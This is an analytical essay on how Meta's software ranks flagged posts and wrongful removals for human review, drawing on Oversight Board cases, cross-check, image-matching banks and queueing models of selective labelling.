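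Meta's stated rule depends on how likely a violation is, not on how severe it would be. Suppose the software gives both a possible death threat and a possible insult a violation probability of 0.4, and Meta doesn't count this as high. The threat's severity may move it up the queue, but if reviewers don't reach it within two days, it can be closed just like the insult. A low probability also moves a post down a ranked queue, so the posts most exposed to closure are the least likely to reach a reviewer.

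A user reported the image of the Indian public figure for pornography. The report closed at the 48-hour limit, and the user's appeal also closed automatically. A reviewer would have had plenty of evidence that the image was AI-generated, because the account described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women and the caption had similar hashtags. Meta removed the image after the Board selected the case, and later disabled the account.

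The category of the report may have been misleading. Meta found that the image did not break its nudity rule, because it didn't meet the company's definition of a close-up. It broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in the company's bullying policy. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organization that helps victims get such images taken down, told the Board that it had never heard of this rule. If Meta's software uses the category of a report to route or score it, users who choose the obvious category may make review less likely. The Board doesn't say whether this happened here.

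In the same decision, the Board considered an explicit AI image of an American public figure. Meta's specialists had already examined an identical copy and added it to a bank of known images, so software removed the new post without anyone reporting it. Meta said press reports had shown that the American image was spreading, but there had been none about the Indian one. It added the Indian image to the bank only after the Board asked why it hadn't done so. The Board pointed out that private individuals can't expect newspapers to cover the images made of them.

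The appeal about the Sudan video, by contrast, closed because Meta was still applying its pandemic policy of keeping reviewers free for high-risk reports, more than three years after introducing it. In an earlier case about Holocaust denial, the Board had asked Meta to say publicly whether it had ended such policies.

An appeal is a weak safeguard if the software that ranked the original report also determines whether anyone reads the appeal. Suppose a post has four opportunities for review, as the Instagram video did, each with a 10% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the post has about a 34% chance of being reviewed at least once (1 − 0.9⁴). If the same low score determines the outcome every time, the chance stays at 10%. Meta has not explained how it ranks appeals against original reports, but if it relies on similar scores for both, one would expect repeated failure.

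The Board worried that a 48-hour wait is itself harmful for victims of sexual deepfakes. Some laws now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. The Board considered whether Meta should exempt this content from automatic closure, but it made no recommendation on closure because it didn't have enough information about how Meta uses automatic closure across different policies.

### The Duterte video and the fact-checkers' queue

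In the Duterte case, a Meta classifier flagged the original video as possible misinformation when a user posted it, and Meta placed it in a queue for outside fact-checkers. Meta also temporarily showed it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States. But the fact-checkers never rated the video because so many similar posts were waiting.

Unrated posts leave this queue after seven days. Meta explained that posts get most of their views in the first few days, so the limit keeps fact-checkers from spending time on posts that few people still see. That is sensible when time is short, but it also means that a popular post can drop out of the queue because it has already been widely seen and caused harm. The original video had about 100,000 views in total, though the Board doesn't say how many came before the seven days were up.

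A shortage of fact-checkers was only part of the problem. Fact-checkers can choose what to check, but Meta can influence their choice by marking a post as urgent or by grouping related posts in a special view for a "Trending Event", such as an election or a crisis. Meta did neither for Duterte's arrest. The Board thought it should have done both, since the arrest of a former head of state was plainly important and false claims about it were spreading quickly.

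Meta could also have saved effort by grouping variants. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had already rated several similar videos false, and Meta automatically extends a rating to posts that are identical or nearly identical. This version had a patriotic song in the background as well as the chants, so the matching software treated it as different. If 50 variants each need a rating, anyone can use up the fact-checkers' time by making small edits. Rappler, one of Meta's fact-checking partners, told the Board that versions of the video were part of an organized campaign.

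The Board considered the changes minor and thought the earlier ratings should have applied. It also accepted that looser matching would cause mistakes. For example, the software might put a "false" label on a post that uses the same footage with new audio explaining that the rally never happened.

A user reported a reshared copy of the video, and Meta closed the report without review. When the user appealed, a human reviewer in the ordinary review process decided to leave the post up. The Board agreed that the post broke no rule that required removal, but said that it should have had a "High-Risk" label, which warns people that a video may have been digitally altered. The reviewer could not add this label, because only Meta's internal teams apply it, after someone has escalated a post to them.

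The Sudan case had a similar gap. Besides supporting the RSF, the video broke a rule against identifying prisoners of war, but Meta enforced that rule only when a post was escalated. Ordinary reviewers had no instructions to look for such violations and no power to act on them. If the video had been ranked higher in the queue, reviewers could have removed it for supporting the RSF, but a post that broke only the prisoner rule might have stayed up even after review.

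When the Board selected the Duterte case in July 2025, Meta put the video back into the fact-checking queue, but fact-checkers again did not rate it. Meta also decided not to add the label then, partly because the post was no longer spreading and, after Meta's slow handling, was more than two months old.

### How delay changed the Haiti decision

The Haiti video came to Meta through its Trusted Partner program, which lets vetted civil society groups report content directly to the company's teams and is meant to catch posts that need local knowledge. In the video, someone shouts that they are going to break the lock of the cell, and another person calls out "they're already dead".

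A partner reported the video 11 days after a user posted it, according to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025). Meta assessed the risk of real-world harm and removed the video eight days after the report. A faster response from Meta could have cut at most eight of the 19 days the video was online.

The Oversight Board found that the video broke Meta's rule against violence and incitement, but its members disagreed about whether Meta should have made an exception for newsworthy content. This exception allows a post to stay up if its value to the public outweighs the risk of harm. The majority thought the risk had fallen far enough after nearly three weeks for the exception to apply, so they ordered Meta to restore the video. The minority did not accept this use of the exception, which would have left the removal in place.

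The value of removing the video so late depends largely on which harm the removal was meant to prevent. The danger to the man in the cell had probably mostly passed after 19 days, but the danger that the video would encourage other mobs could last as long as the violence did. Meta's *Haitian Police Station Video* (2024) describes months of rising gang violence and a vigilante movement, Bwa Kale, suspected of killing alleged gang members in retaliation. This supports keeping the video down, even after a long delay. But the video was also evidence of what was happening in the country, and it kept that value over time.

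The case also points to a limitation in the scoring formulas that Meta's researchers have published, which update a post's expected views while it waits but don't lower its severity as an immediate danger passes. For a call to attack someone today, the harm per view may be very high for a few hours and much lower next week. A scheduler that ignores this drop could leave the post waiting too long and then have a reviewer remove it when the reasons for removing it are weak.

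Meta accepted the Board's recommendation to assess how quickly it answers its partners. Meta's figures show faster responses in the second quarter of 2024 than in the second quarter of 2022, despite a fourfold increase in reported content.

| Trusted Partner reports worldwide | Apr–Jun 2022 | Apr–Jun 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
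| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces of content sent for further policy review | Over 40 | Over 600 |

The median doesn't help much in judging a case like Haiti's, which took eight days, because it can fall while the difficult cases stay as slow as before. The share of cases that took more than five days is more useful, but the number of reports also grew. Although that share fell between the 2022 and 2024 quarters, the number of pieces of content that took more than five days rose from about 3,700 to about 9,300. These are rough estimates because they apply Meta's percentages to individual pieces of content, while Meta calculates them by case, and a case may cover several posts.

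### The Board's remedies and Meta's replies

Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's broader recommendations. The table sorts the failures by type and gives the most relevant remedy for each. Some posts had more than one problem.

| Failure | Clearest example | Board's remedy | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | Sudan video | Audit the training data of the video classifier | Accepted in full |
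| Automatic closure | Indian public figure | Assess and reduce the risks, with no formal recommendation | No formal reply required |
| Too little reviewer capacity | Duterte video | Create a separate queue for posts similar to ones already fact-checked | Said it would review the recommendation |
| Slow expert channel | Haiti video | Measure response times to trusted partners | Accepted in full |
| Wrong decision after review | Instagram video | Treat AI impersonation as a sign that consent is missing | Assessing feasibility, with strong doubts |

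Nine of the 13 recommendations in these decisions are about how Meta words or explains its rules, or how users report violations. Only the audit of training data deals directly with the scores that rank posts. Meta agreed to check whether the data covers enough languages, dialects, regions and conflicts, but said it would give the results to the Board confidentially. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a video like the one from Sudan would get a higher score today.

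The Board also noted that sending more conflict-related posts to human review would probably require more reviewers. It didn't formally recommend adding them, and Meta made no commitment on reviewer numbers in its reply. Without more reviewers, raising the scores of such posts would push other posts out of review. Meta did agree to let ordinary reviewers in Sudan remove posts that identify prisoners of war. It said this content is often too nuanced for classifiers to detect, so it sometimes searches for keywords instead, which finds fewer posts.

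The proposed queue for the Duterte case would let fact-checkers see likely variants of a false claim together, without automatically labelling all of them. This could save time even without more fact-checkers. On the day of the decision, Meta said it would respond after reviewing the Board's recommendations (Meta, *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, 2025).

Progress on sexual deepfakes has been slow. In 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to treat AI generation as a sign of missing consent and to put its rules on such images in one place. In October 2025 Meta extended its rule on intimate imagery to cover AI-generated images, but it still required separate evidence that the person shown had not consented. Nearly two years after making its recommendations, the Board said Meta had not meaningfully implemented them.

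Its new proposal is narrower, covering only AI-generated sexualized impersonations of real people. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated in September, Meta says it is assessing the feasibility of all three new recommendations but does not believe this one is workable. It argues that some people willingly share AI-generated images of themselves, and that the strict penalties for non-consensual imagery would be disproportionate in those cases. This concern is reasonable for images with no sign of a victim, but less persuasive when someone has reported that the image imitates a particular person who objects to it.

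The Board also wants reporting forms worldwide to have a separate category for AI impersonation, and it wants users to be able to name trusted friends or relatives who can report intimate images for them. Meta says the main difficulty with letting others report is verifying that they have the user's permission. It points to StopNCII.org, a service that lets people create digital fingerprints of intimate images so that participating platforms can find copies. Fingerprints help against an image that keeps reappearing, but they can't identify a new AI video that nobody has fingerprinted.

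Trusted contacts might not have helped the woman in the Instagram case either, because she had closed her account and might have been unable to name a contact. Some Board members therefore thought Meta should consider letting users report on behalf of people they recognize who have no account.

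## Ranking likely mistakes for a second review

Meta also needs reviewers for the opposite problem, wrongful removals. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022), Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules at the time of the Board's inquiry. Even if 99% of those decisions were correct, Meta would still make about a million mistakes a day.

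The 99% figure is hypothetical, but it shows how few mistakes a second human review can reach. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports that cross-check, the company's main program for double-checking decisions, handled an average of several thousand cases a day in late 2021. If reviewers checked 5,000 cases and found that 70% were mistakes, they would correct 3,500, or about one in 290 of the million mistakes. As with harmful posts, the ranking largely determines which mistakes anyone finds.

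### One queue before removal and one after

Meta has used two ranked queues to look for wrongful removals. One of them, *General Secondary Review*, checks decisions before Meta enforces them. It is part of cross-check, and Meta had extended it to all users by early 2022. When a person or a classifier decides that a post breaks a rule, a program called the cross-check ranker scores the post. If the score is high enough, Meta holds back the penalty and queues the post for another reviewer.

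High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) uses software to find removals that may have been mistakes and rank them for review. The ranking factors come from the Oversight Board's opinion and its *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022).

| | General Secondary Review | HIPO |
|---|---|---|
| The post while it waits | Stays online | Stays offline |
| If no reviewer gets to it | Meta applies the penalty after two to four days | It stays offline, unless it matches a post that reviewers have cleared |
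| Topic sensitivity (a trending or sensitive subject) | Counts | Counts |
| Probability of a mistake | Counts | Counts |
| Predicted reach | Counts | Counts |
| Entity sensitivity (who posted it) | Counts | Counts |
| Severity of the penalty | Counts | Not among the factors Meta listed |

The cross-check ranker gives the most weight to topic and entity sensitivity. Entity sensitivity depends partly on how far up the company a complaint would go. Meta's "extremely high severity" tag marks a risk that the matter will reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. Two posts that are equally likely to be mistakes can therefore get different scores because one author could cause Meta more trouble.

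If nobody reviews a post in General Secondary Review in time, Meta goes ahead with the removal. This is the opposite of what happens with an unread user report, which closes and leaves the post up. When reviewers did reach posts in General Secondary Review, they overturned about 80% of the original decisions in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was probably removing many permitted posts because nobody got to them in time. The unread posts ranked lower, so the share of mistakes among them may have been below 70%. But a ranker that gives most weight to the topic and the author may not separate mistakes from correct decisions very well.

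### An Urdu newspaper's post about the Taliban

In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for women and girls. The post had about 300 views. A user clicked to report it but never finished, and the click still triggered a classifier that checked the post and sent it for review. An Urdu-speaking reviewer decided that the post praised a terrorist organization and removed it.

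The newspaper appealed the next day, and another Urdu-speaking reviewer made the same mistake. The post then entered the HIPO queue, where nobody reviewed it. Meta restored it on 25 February, 36 days after the removal, because the Board had selected the case. The company then accepted that its rules allow news reporting about banned groups.

Meta told the Oversight Board that other posts in the queue had higher scores and that it had limited capacity for Urdu, which has about 230 million speakers. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on HIPO, and they also covered other queues. But that staffing figure is for mid-2022, several months after Meta restored the post, and the Board doesn't give the length of the queue, so it is hard to tell whether a few more reviewers would have been enough.

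The low score is surprising, because the post was about a sensitive topic and came from India's largest-circulation Urdu newspaper. The Board thought it should have ranked high enough for review. The post's small audience probably lowered its score. The software may also have treated two reviewers' agreement as evidence that the removal was correct, though Meta hasn't said so.

Meta hasn't published the formula that combines HIPO's factors, but multiplying the chance of a mistake by the expected views shows how reach can push a post like this down the queue. If the removal of a news report has an 80% chance of being a mistake and the report would get 300 views, its score is 0.8 × 300 = 240. If the removal of a celebrity clip has a 5% chance of being a mistake and the clip would get 20,000 views, its score is 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000. Reviewers would have to check 20 such clips, on average, to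 find one mistake, yet every clip would come before the news report.

An author also loses more than the views the removed post would have received. Meta gave both the page and the administrator who posted the report a standard strike and a severe strike. The administrator couldn't create public posts for three days and couldn't use live video or advertising for longer. Suppose an administrator normally publishes 20 posts a day, each with 300 views. They would lose 18,000 views during a three-day ban, 60 times as many as the removed post would have had. A score that excludes the penalty leaves out nearly all of this loss. Restoring the post later can't fully undo the loss, because the administrator has already served part of the ban.

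### Why the second reviewer repeated the error

Both reviewers had a plausible reason for their decision. Meta banned "praise" of terrorist organizations, and its internal guidance extended this to content that "makes people think more positively about" such a group. News that the Taliban would let girls go to school could well have that effect. The rules allowed reporting, but the guidance didn't define that exception. Reviewers were supposed to remove a post if the user's intention was unclear. Meta couldn't explain the two decisions because it doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons.

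A second review works best when reviewers make different mistakes. If they all follow the same misleading instruction, more reviews can make the result worse. The table assumes that each reviewer decides without knowing what the others decided.

| Chance that one reviewer is wrong about this kind of post | Chance that two are both wrong | Chance that a majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
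| 80% | 64% | 89.6% |

This limits what Meta can achieve with *Dynamic Multi Review*, a system that sends some cases for further reviews until a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as a post's virality, views and potential for harm. The system should catch most careless errors. But if the guidance leads 80% of reviewers to misread news reports as praise, a majority vote of three reviewers raises the error rate to about 90%, and the agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

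A reviewer with different instructions or more context would have helped the newspaper more than a third reviewer with the same guidance. Meta has specialists who can make exceptions to its rules and consider context that ordinary reviewers can't. At the time of the Board's inquiry, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement reached these specialists through cross-check.

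### Guaranteed review for users on Meta's lists

The newspaper's page once had cross-check protection but lost it when Meta updated the program. The Board thought Meta probably wouldn't have removed the post if the page had still been on the list of protected accounts.

The list-based part of cross-check is now called Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. If an account on the list posts something that appears to break a rule, Meta guarantees another human review before it acts. In October 2021, about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, had this protection in some form. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add a name to the list.

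A regional team reviews the post first. If it finds a violation, a specialist team must confirm the decision, and difficult cases can then go to legal, policy and communications staff, and after them to senior executives. Counting the original decision, a post can get up to five reviews. If any reviewer finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up.

This rule protects permitted posts but gives a violation several chances to stay up. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a violation, two further reviews let 19% of violations through (1 − 0.9²). Meta's research found that users saw rule-breaking posts because of delays and mistaken decisions to overturn removals.

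Meta argues that some mistakes do much more damage than others. Wrongly removing a page or a very large group can affect millions of people, and voters have an interest in seeing what their leaders say. The lists also include journalists in conflict zones and human rights defenders, whose opponents may try to silence them with mass reports. Meta also says it wants to protect its relationships with business partners, and that everyone on the lists must follow the same rules.

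The argument is strongest for people who face false reports. Their identity is useful evidence that a flag may be wrong, and a list is a simple way to use that evidence. The argument is weaker for celebrities and advertisers, because fame or spending doesn't make a flag more likely to be mistaken. Their place on the list mainly reflects how much trouble a mistake would cause.

The Oversight Board found that the program served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments. Meta had a team that made sure eligible government officials were listed and clear criteria for businesses, such as how much they spent. But it had no comprehensive system for finding the journalists and activists who needed protection. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of listed entities and 42% of the content reviewed through the list. The Board also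 disputed that the same rules applied to everyone in practice, because Meta always sent posts from listed accounts to specialists, who could make exceptions, before removing them.

The lists also take reviewers away from everyone else. Regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first and used whatever time was left for General Secondary Review. The overturn rate for listed accounts varied between 30% and 90% over about a year, while the rate for General Secondary Review was 70% to 80% in the months for which the Board gives figures. When the rate for listed accounts was lowest, reviewers would probably have reversed more than twice as many decisions per hour on the general queue, assuming reviews took equally long. Meta guaranteed review based on who had posted, even when decisions in another queue were more likely to be wrong.

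### The harm done while a post waits

Meta's target for the regional team's review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. A final decision on a post from a listed account took more than five days on average, and the longest wait was 222 days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria.

Meta said that the posts with long waits were ones it had classed as low severity, but serious posts sometimes waited too. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and they stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog. The Guardian reported that an internal review counted 56 million views of the images on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed them. Almost any ranking by severity and audience should have put this case at the front, since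 the violation was serious and the account had more than 100 million followers. Meta's usual penalty would have been to disable the account, but it only removed the content.

A large audience makes it more important to review a flagged post quickly, but it is a poor reason to leave the post up while it waits. Let *m* be the probability that the flag is mistaken, *h* the harm per view if the post breaks the rules, and *v* the value per view if it doesn't. Leaving the post up causes an expected harm of (1 − *m*) × *h* per view, and hiding it loses an expected value of *m* × *v* per view. The number of views multiplies both equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

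For example, if *m* is 0.5, *h* is 10 and *v* is 1, the expected loss per view is 5 if the post stays up and 0.5 if it is hidden. The platform should hide it until a reviewer decides, whether it has 300 viewers or 30 million. If *h* is 0.5, the expected loss from leaving it up falls to 0.25 per view, so leaving it up is better. This supports the Board's recommendation that Meta remove or hide potentially severe violations during the extra review and use milder measures, such as demotion, for less severe ones.

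Meta preferred to leave up posts from listed accounts, partly because of what it called the "perception of censorship". But it also told the Board that "most views happen when content is fresh". If a post gets most of its audience in the first two days, removing it after five has little effect, so the delay works almost like an exemption.

### An overturn rate doesn't measure accuracy

Meta described the overturn rate, the share of decisions that the extra review reverses, as "the efficacy rate of the cross-check system". A high rate could mean that reviewers are correcting many mistakes, or that they are too lenient with important accounts.

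Suppose 100 posts are waiting and 50 of them break the rules. Perfect reviewers would clear the other 50, so the overturn rate would be 50%. Lenient reviewers might also clear 20 of the violations. Their overturn rate would be 70%, which looks better even though they would have made 20 mistakes.

To tell the difference, Meta could ask independent reviewers to decide a sample of the same posts without knowing who wrote them, then compare the results with those for ordinary review. In May 2021, the Board asked for error rates from both kinds of review. By December 2022, Meta had not shown the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate. This is a serious gap for a program that had been running since 2013. There is good evidence that cross-check delayed the removal of harmful posts, but much less on how often it led to the right decision.

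### A cartoon in the wrong database

Meta makes most of its repeated removals without judging each post anew. Its Media Matching Service keeps banks of digital fingerprints of images and videos, and software can remove any post that matches an entry. One wrong entry can therefore cause many wrongful removals.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes such a case. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of three police officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to an image bank covering criminal organizations. Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, but this evidently did not keep the cartoon out.

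By then the post had only three views, so a ranking based on reach would have put it near the bottom. But other users had posted the same cartoon, and Meta had removed their posts too. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won (about 98%). Reviewers restored those posts one at a time while the image stayed in the bank, but the reviewer of the appeal in the Board's case upheld the removal under a different rule.

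Meta's system for spotting this pattern alerted engineers around the time of the removal. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry and taken it out.

An entry like this needs its own place in the review queue. Suppose it removes 50 posts a day and the appeals suggest a 90% chance that it is wrong. Each day's delay causes an expected 45 wrongful removals. Reviewing the entry would stop them all, while reviewing an appeal restores one post. Successful appeals should therefore raise the priority of both similar appeals and the database entry behind the removals. The same applies to written rules. If news outlets keep winning appeals against removals for praise, reviewing the guidance is more urgent than reviewing the next news report.

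Appeals are imperfect evidence, because people who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal, and an image may be acceptable in one post but not in another. These problems might matter if 30% of appeals had succeeded, but they can't plausibly explain a 98% success rate. The right threshold for suspending an entry also depends on how much harm a day's pause in removals could do, which is little for a cartoon but could be a great deal for a child abuse image.

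Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals and a reasonable success rate, so that reviewers can check the bank entry they match. Some teams already had the feature, and Meta expected more to adopt it. For some established banks, staff pull out entries with many appeals within 48 hours for possible review. Meta said it would keep separate standards for each bank because the banks serve different purposes.

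Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That concern is reasonable for a single statistic, but in the Colombian case the later step corrected 210 removals without fixing what had caused them, and an error rate for the bank would reveal that kind of failure. Meta also barred the Board from publishing the total number of posts it had removed because of the cartoon.

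### What Meta has changed

The Board asked Meta to review HIPO's ranking, including whether it needed to be more sensitive to news reporting, and to increase HIPO's review capacity across languages. In its update for the last quarter of 2022, Meta (2023) said that it had combined the ranking systems of its mistake-prevention tools and introduced the new system worldwide, after experiments in ten languages, including Urdu. A shared ranking lets the company move reviewers to the queue where they are most useful. Meta called the experiments a success but did not report how many more mistakes reviewers found.

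The change also doesn't necessarily help small audiences. If the shared ranking underrates an Urdu news report, the report can still be placed behind thousands of other cases. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* says the company planned to explore better criteria for selecting HIPO cases in early 2023. It was also considering tags that reviewers could use to mark posts allowed under an exception, such as the one for news. These tags could help Meta find exceptions that reviewers often miss, although Meta had previously avoided asking reviewers for explanations because they take up reviewing time.

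Meta agreed to implement 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations on cross-check fully and 15 in part. It rejected five and said it would study the remaining one. It promised to clear the backlog, set deadlines for reviews and use reviewers who speak the relevant language wherever possible. It said it already removed some extremely severe content while the extra review was pending, and agreed to look for other ways to limit harm during the wait.

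Meta has done some of this. An undated Oversight Board report says that Meta cleared the outstanding backlog of posts from listed users and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. These exemptions go further than cross-check because they automatically block certain penalties for chosen accounts. In 2022, Meta applied about a thousand of them a day.

Clearing a backlog helps people harmed by delays, but it doesn't show that decisions became more accurate. Meta had said that when volumes rose sharply, it might let posts from listed accounts time out and apply the previous decision, as it does in General Secondary Review. That shortens the queue without further human review.

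Meta refused to mark the accounts on its lists publicly, saying this would make them targets for attackers and encourage people to exploit the system. Users can now ask to be left off the lists, though Meta won't tell them whether they are on one. Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts receive during the extra review. That figure would be the most direct measure of the program's harm, and publishing a total wouldn't identify any account.

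The Board had also suggested using past overturn rates to decide how to treat posts while they await review. Meta said it would study the rates but not base new decisions on them, because that could presume a violation before anyone had reviewed the post. This is a fair objection to treating a whole region or language as suspect. It is less convincing when the rates are for a particular rule or database entry, especially since Meta's rankers already estimate the probability of a mistake, presumably from earlier decisions.

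In the second half of 2025, Meta launched the first version of a system for measuring enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness, and said it would share performance data with the Board as the system matured. Meta would need to report accuracy separately for cross-check and ordinary review to show whether the extra reviews are worth the delay.

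## What a ranked queue cannot learn about the posts it skips

A platform finds out whether a post breaks the rules mainly by having a person review it. Reviewers' decisions then serve as labels for training the classifiers that select the next posts for review. The ranking therefore determines which posts get labels, and so what the classifiers can learn. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

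Suppose users invent a coded insult. The classifier gives posts containing it a violation probability of 0.02, and reviewers only have time for posts above 0.30. No reviewer sees the insult, so the next set of training data has no labelled example of it. The retrained classifier still scores these posts at about 0.02, and reviewers skip them again. The score may even fall if the platform treats reports it closed unread as examples of harmless posts. Meanwhile, reviewers label thousands of familiar violations, so the classifier gets better at detecting those, and its accuracy rises in tests on reviewed posts.

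A user's report doesn't necessarily break this cycle, because the software may rank the reported post by the same low score. Reviewing posts in chronological order is less vulnerable to the cycle because it ignores the score.

### A model in which reviews also train the software

Lykouris and Weng, whose rule for adjusting the review threshold to the length of the queue came up earlier, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, posts come in types, such as text posts and videos. The software can detect a post's type, but only a review reveals how harmful the individual post is. For each new post, the software decides whether to leave it up or remove it (classification) and whether to put it in the review queue (admission). Whenever a reviewer is free, the software picks the next post to review (scheduling).

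An unreviewed post causes an expected loss in every period of its lifetime, meaning the time during which people view it. If the post stays up, the loss is the harm it may do, and if the software removes it, the loss is the value it may have had. Let *r* be the smaller of these two expected losses and *ℓ* the post's lifetime. Going without review then costs *r* × *ℓ*, provided that the software makes the better of the two automatic decisions. The rule admits a post if

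*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and *β* sets how readily posts enter the queue. The scheduler then takes a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle that type.

One of the simulations has two types of post. A harmful post adds 1 unit of loss per period if it stays up, and a harmless one adds 1 unit per period if the software removes it.

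| | Text post | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is harmful | 50% | 95% |
| Expected loss per period if left up | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Expected loss per period if removed | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Lifetime in periods | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss without review, with the better automatic decision | 5,000 | 50 |

If the software had these numbers, it would remove every video and send only text posts to reviewers. But at the start it has no labels for either type.

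### Why an optimistic score can fail

A common way to handle missing information is to set estimates high when they are uncertain. The software estimates *r* from past reviews, adds a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate, and uses the total in the admission rule. A type with few labels gets a high score, so it should reach a reviewer. If the score was too high, the new labels correct it.

In the simulation, this never happens for videos. With no labels, the optimistic value of *r* for a video is 1, the maximum, so reviewing it is worth at most 1 × 1,000 = 1,000. Reviewing a text post is worth at least about 5,000. With the *β* that Lykouris and Weng use (about 0.007), the rule stops admitting videos once eight are waiting, but the text queue can grow to 36 posts or more. Text posts also arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, so their queue stays longer than the video queue, and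 the scheduler always picks a text post.

About 38,000 videos arrive over the 100,000 periods of the simulation, and reviewers see none of them. Without labels, the software's estimate of a video's average harm stays at zero, so it leaves every video up, although 95% are harmful. The loss per video is then 950 units instead of 50. Removing posts by default wouldn't solve the problem, because the software could then remove every post of a mostly harmless type that reviewers never see.

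The optimistic score fails because it values a review only for correcting the decision on the post reviewed. Reviewing a text post is worth more by that measure, but a few dozen video reviews would also have corrected the decisions on tens of thousands of later videos.

### A separate queue for learning

To address this, Lykouris and Weng add a second, *label-driven* queue. A post qualifies if it isn't yet clear whether posts of its type do more harm than good on average, meaning the confidence interval for the type's average harm extends clearly to both sides of zero. This queue holds only one post at a time, and reviewers take that post before any other.

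With the simulation's settings, roughly 85 labels are enough to establish that videos are harmful on average. The software then removes them automatically, and their total loss falls sharply. The advantage over the optimistic score is largest when videos last a moderate amount of time. If they disappear quickly, misjudging them matters little, and if they last nearly as long as text posts, the optimistic score gets them reviewed anyway.

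Reviewing posts to learn about their type delays other posts. A review takes two periods on average in this simulation, so 85 video reviews hold up everything else for about 170 periods. The software's optimism about unfamiliar types also lengthens the ordinary queue. Before it has any labels for text posts, it admits them until about 71 are waiting, twice as many as it would if it used their true *r*. Borderline types need many more labels, because halving the distance between a type's average harm and zero roughly quadruples the number needed.

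Text posts are an extreme case because their average harm is exactly zero. By the paper's formula, the software would keep sending them to the label-driven queue until it had about 1.8 million labels. This matters little in the simulation, where text posts are worth reviewing anyway, but on a real platform a few types of post with average harm near zero could take up the queue meant for learning.

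The main guarantee concerns *regret*, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark knows each type's average losses and never makes an admitted post wait, but it has the same limited number of reviewers. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that shrink in proportion to 1/*T*, the regret is at most

*w*√(*Kℓ*) + *Kℓ*/√*T*

where *K* is the number of types, *ℓ* the longest lifetime, *T* the number of periods, and *w* the length of the time windows within which the benchmark can shift reviews. The first term is the price of balancing unreviewed posts against delay. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, it grows tenfold, while the regret from sending every post to people, or none, can grow a hundredfold. The second term is the price of learning, and it falls by nine-tenths if the system runs 100 times longer. Lykouris and Weng also prove that the dependence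 on √*ℓ* is unavoidable for a broad class of rules, even when the average harm of each type is known.

Real posts come in far too many types to collect labels for each one, so an extended version of the method shares labels between posts with similar features. All versions assume that reviewers are always right and that a type's average harm doesn't change. A more basic limitation is that the software can estimate uncertainty only for types it can tell apart. If the coded insult looks like ordinary talk about football, the software groups it with that harmless, well-understood type and doesn't request labels for it.

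Changing patterns also put pressure on reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that when a model's reliability drifts, lowering the threshold for human review can hold risky cases in the queue until people get to them. But beyond a certain combination of case arrivals and drift, no rule can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever.

### How Meta's queue explores

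The optimistic score comes from research on *bandit* problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts learns only about the ones they play, so it can be worth trying a machine that looks slightly worse. Similarly, the platform learns a post's true severity only if someone reviews it.

Avadhanula and colleagues describe a ranking system at Meta that uses such a method. It adds a margin for uncertainty to its severity estimate for each bin of scores. If the posts in a bin have similar scores, the margin is roughly *σ*√(log(1/*δ*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of labels, *σ* measures how much the labels vary around the estimate, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the true value is higher than the estimate plus the margin.

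Suppose one bin has an estimated severity of 2.0 from 400 labels, with a margin of 0.2, and another has an estimate of 1.5 from 25 labels, with a margin of 0.8. Adding the margins gives 2.2 and 2.3, so the second bin goes first. If another 75 labels leave its estimate at 1.5, its margin halves to 0.4 and it drops behind the first. Because the system gives older decisions less weight, the margin grows again when new labels stop coming, and reviewers eventually return to the bin.

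This protects against outdated estimates for a bin, but much less against missing a rare violation within it. Suppose a low-scoring bin has a million posts and 100 of them contain the new insult. If reviewers check 500 at random, they have only about a 5% chance of finding even one. If they find none, the system has 500 labels suggesting that the bin is harmless, which is true on average, and it directs reviews elsewhere. Meta also estimates severity only from each model's highest-scoring posts, so its exploration probably reveals little about the lowest-scoring ones.

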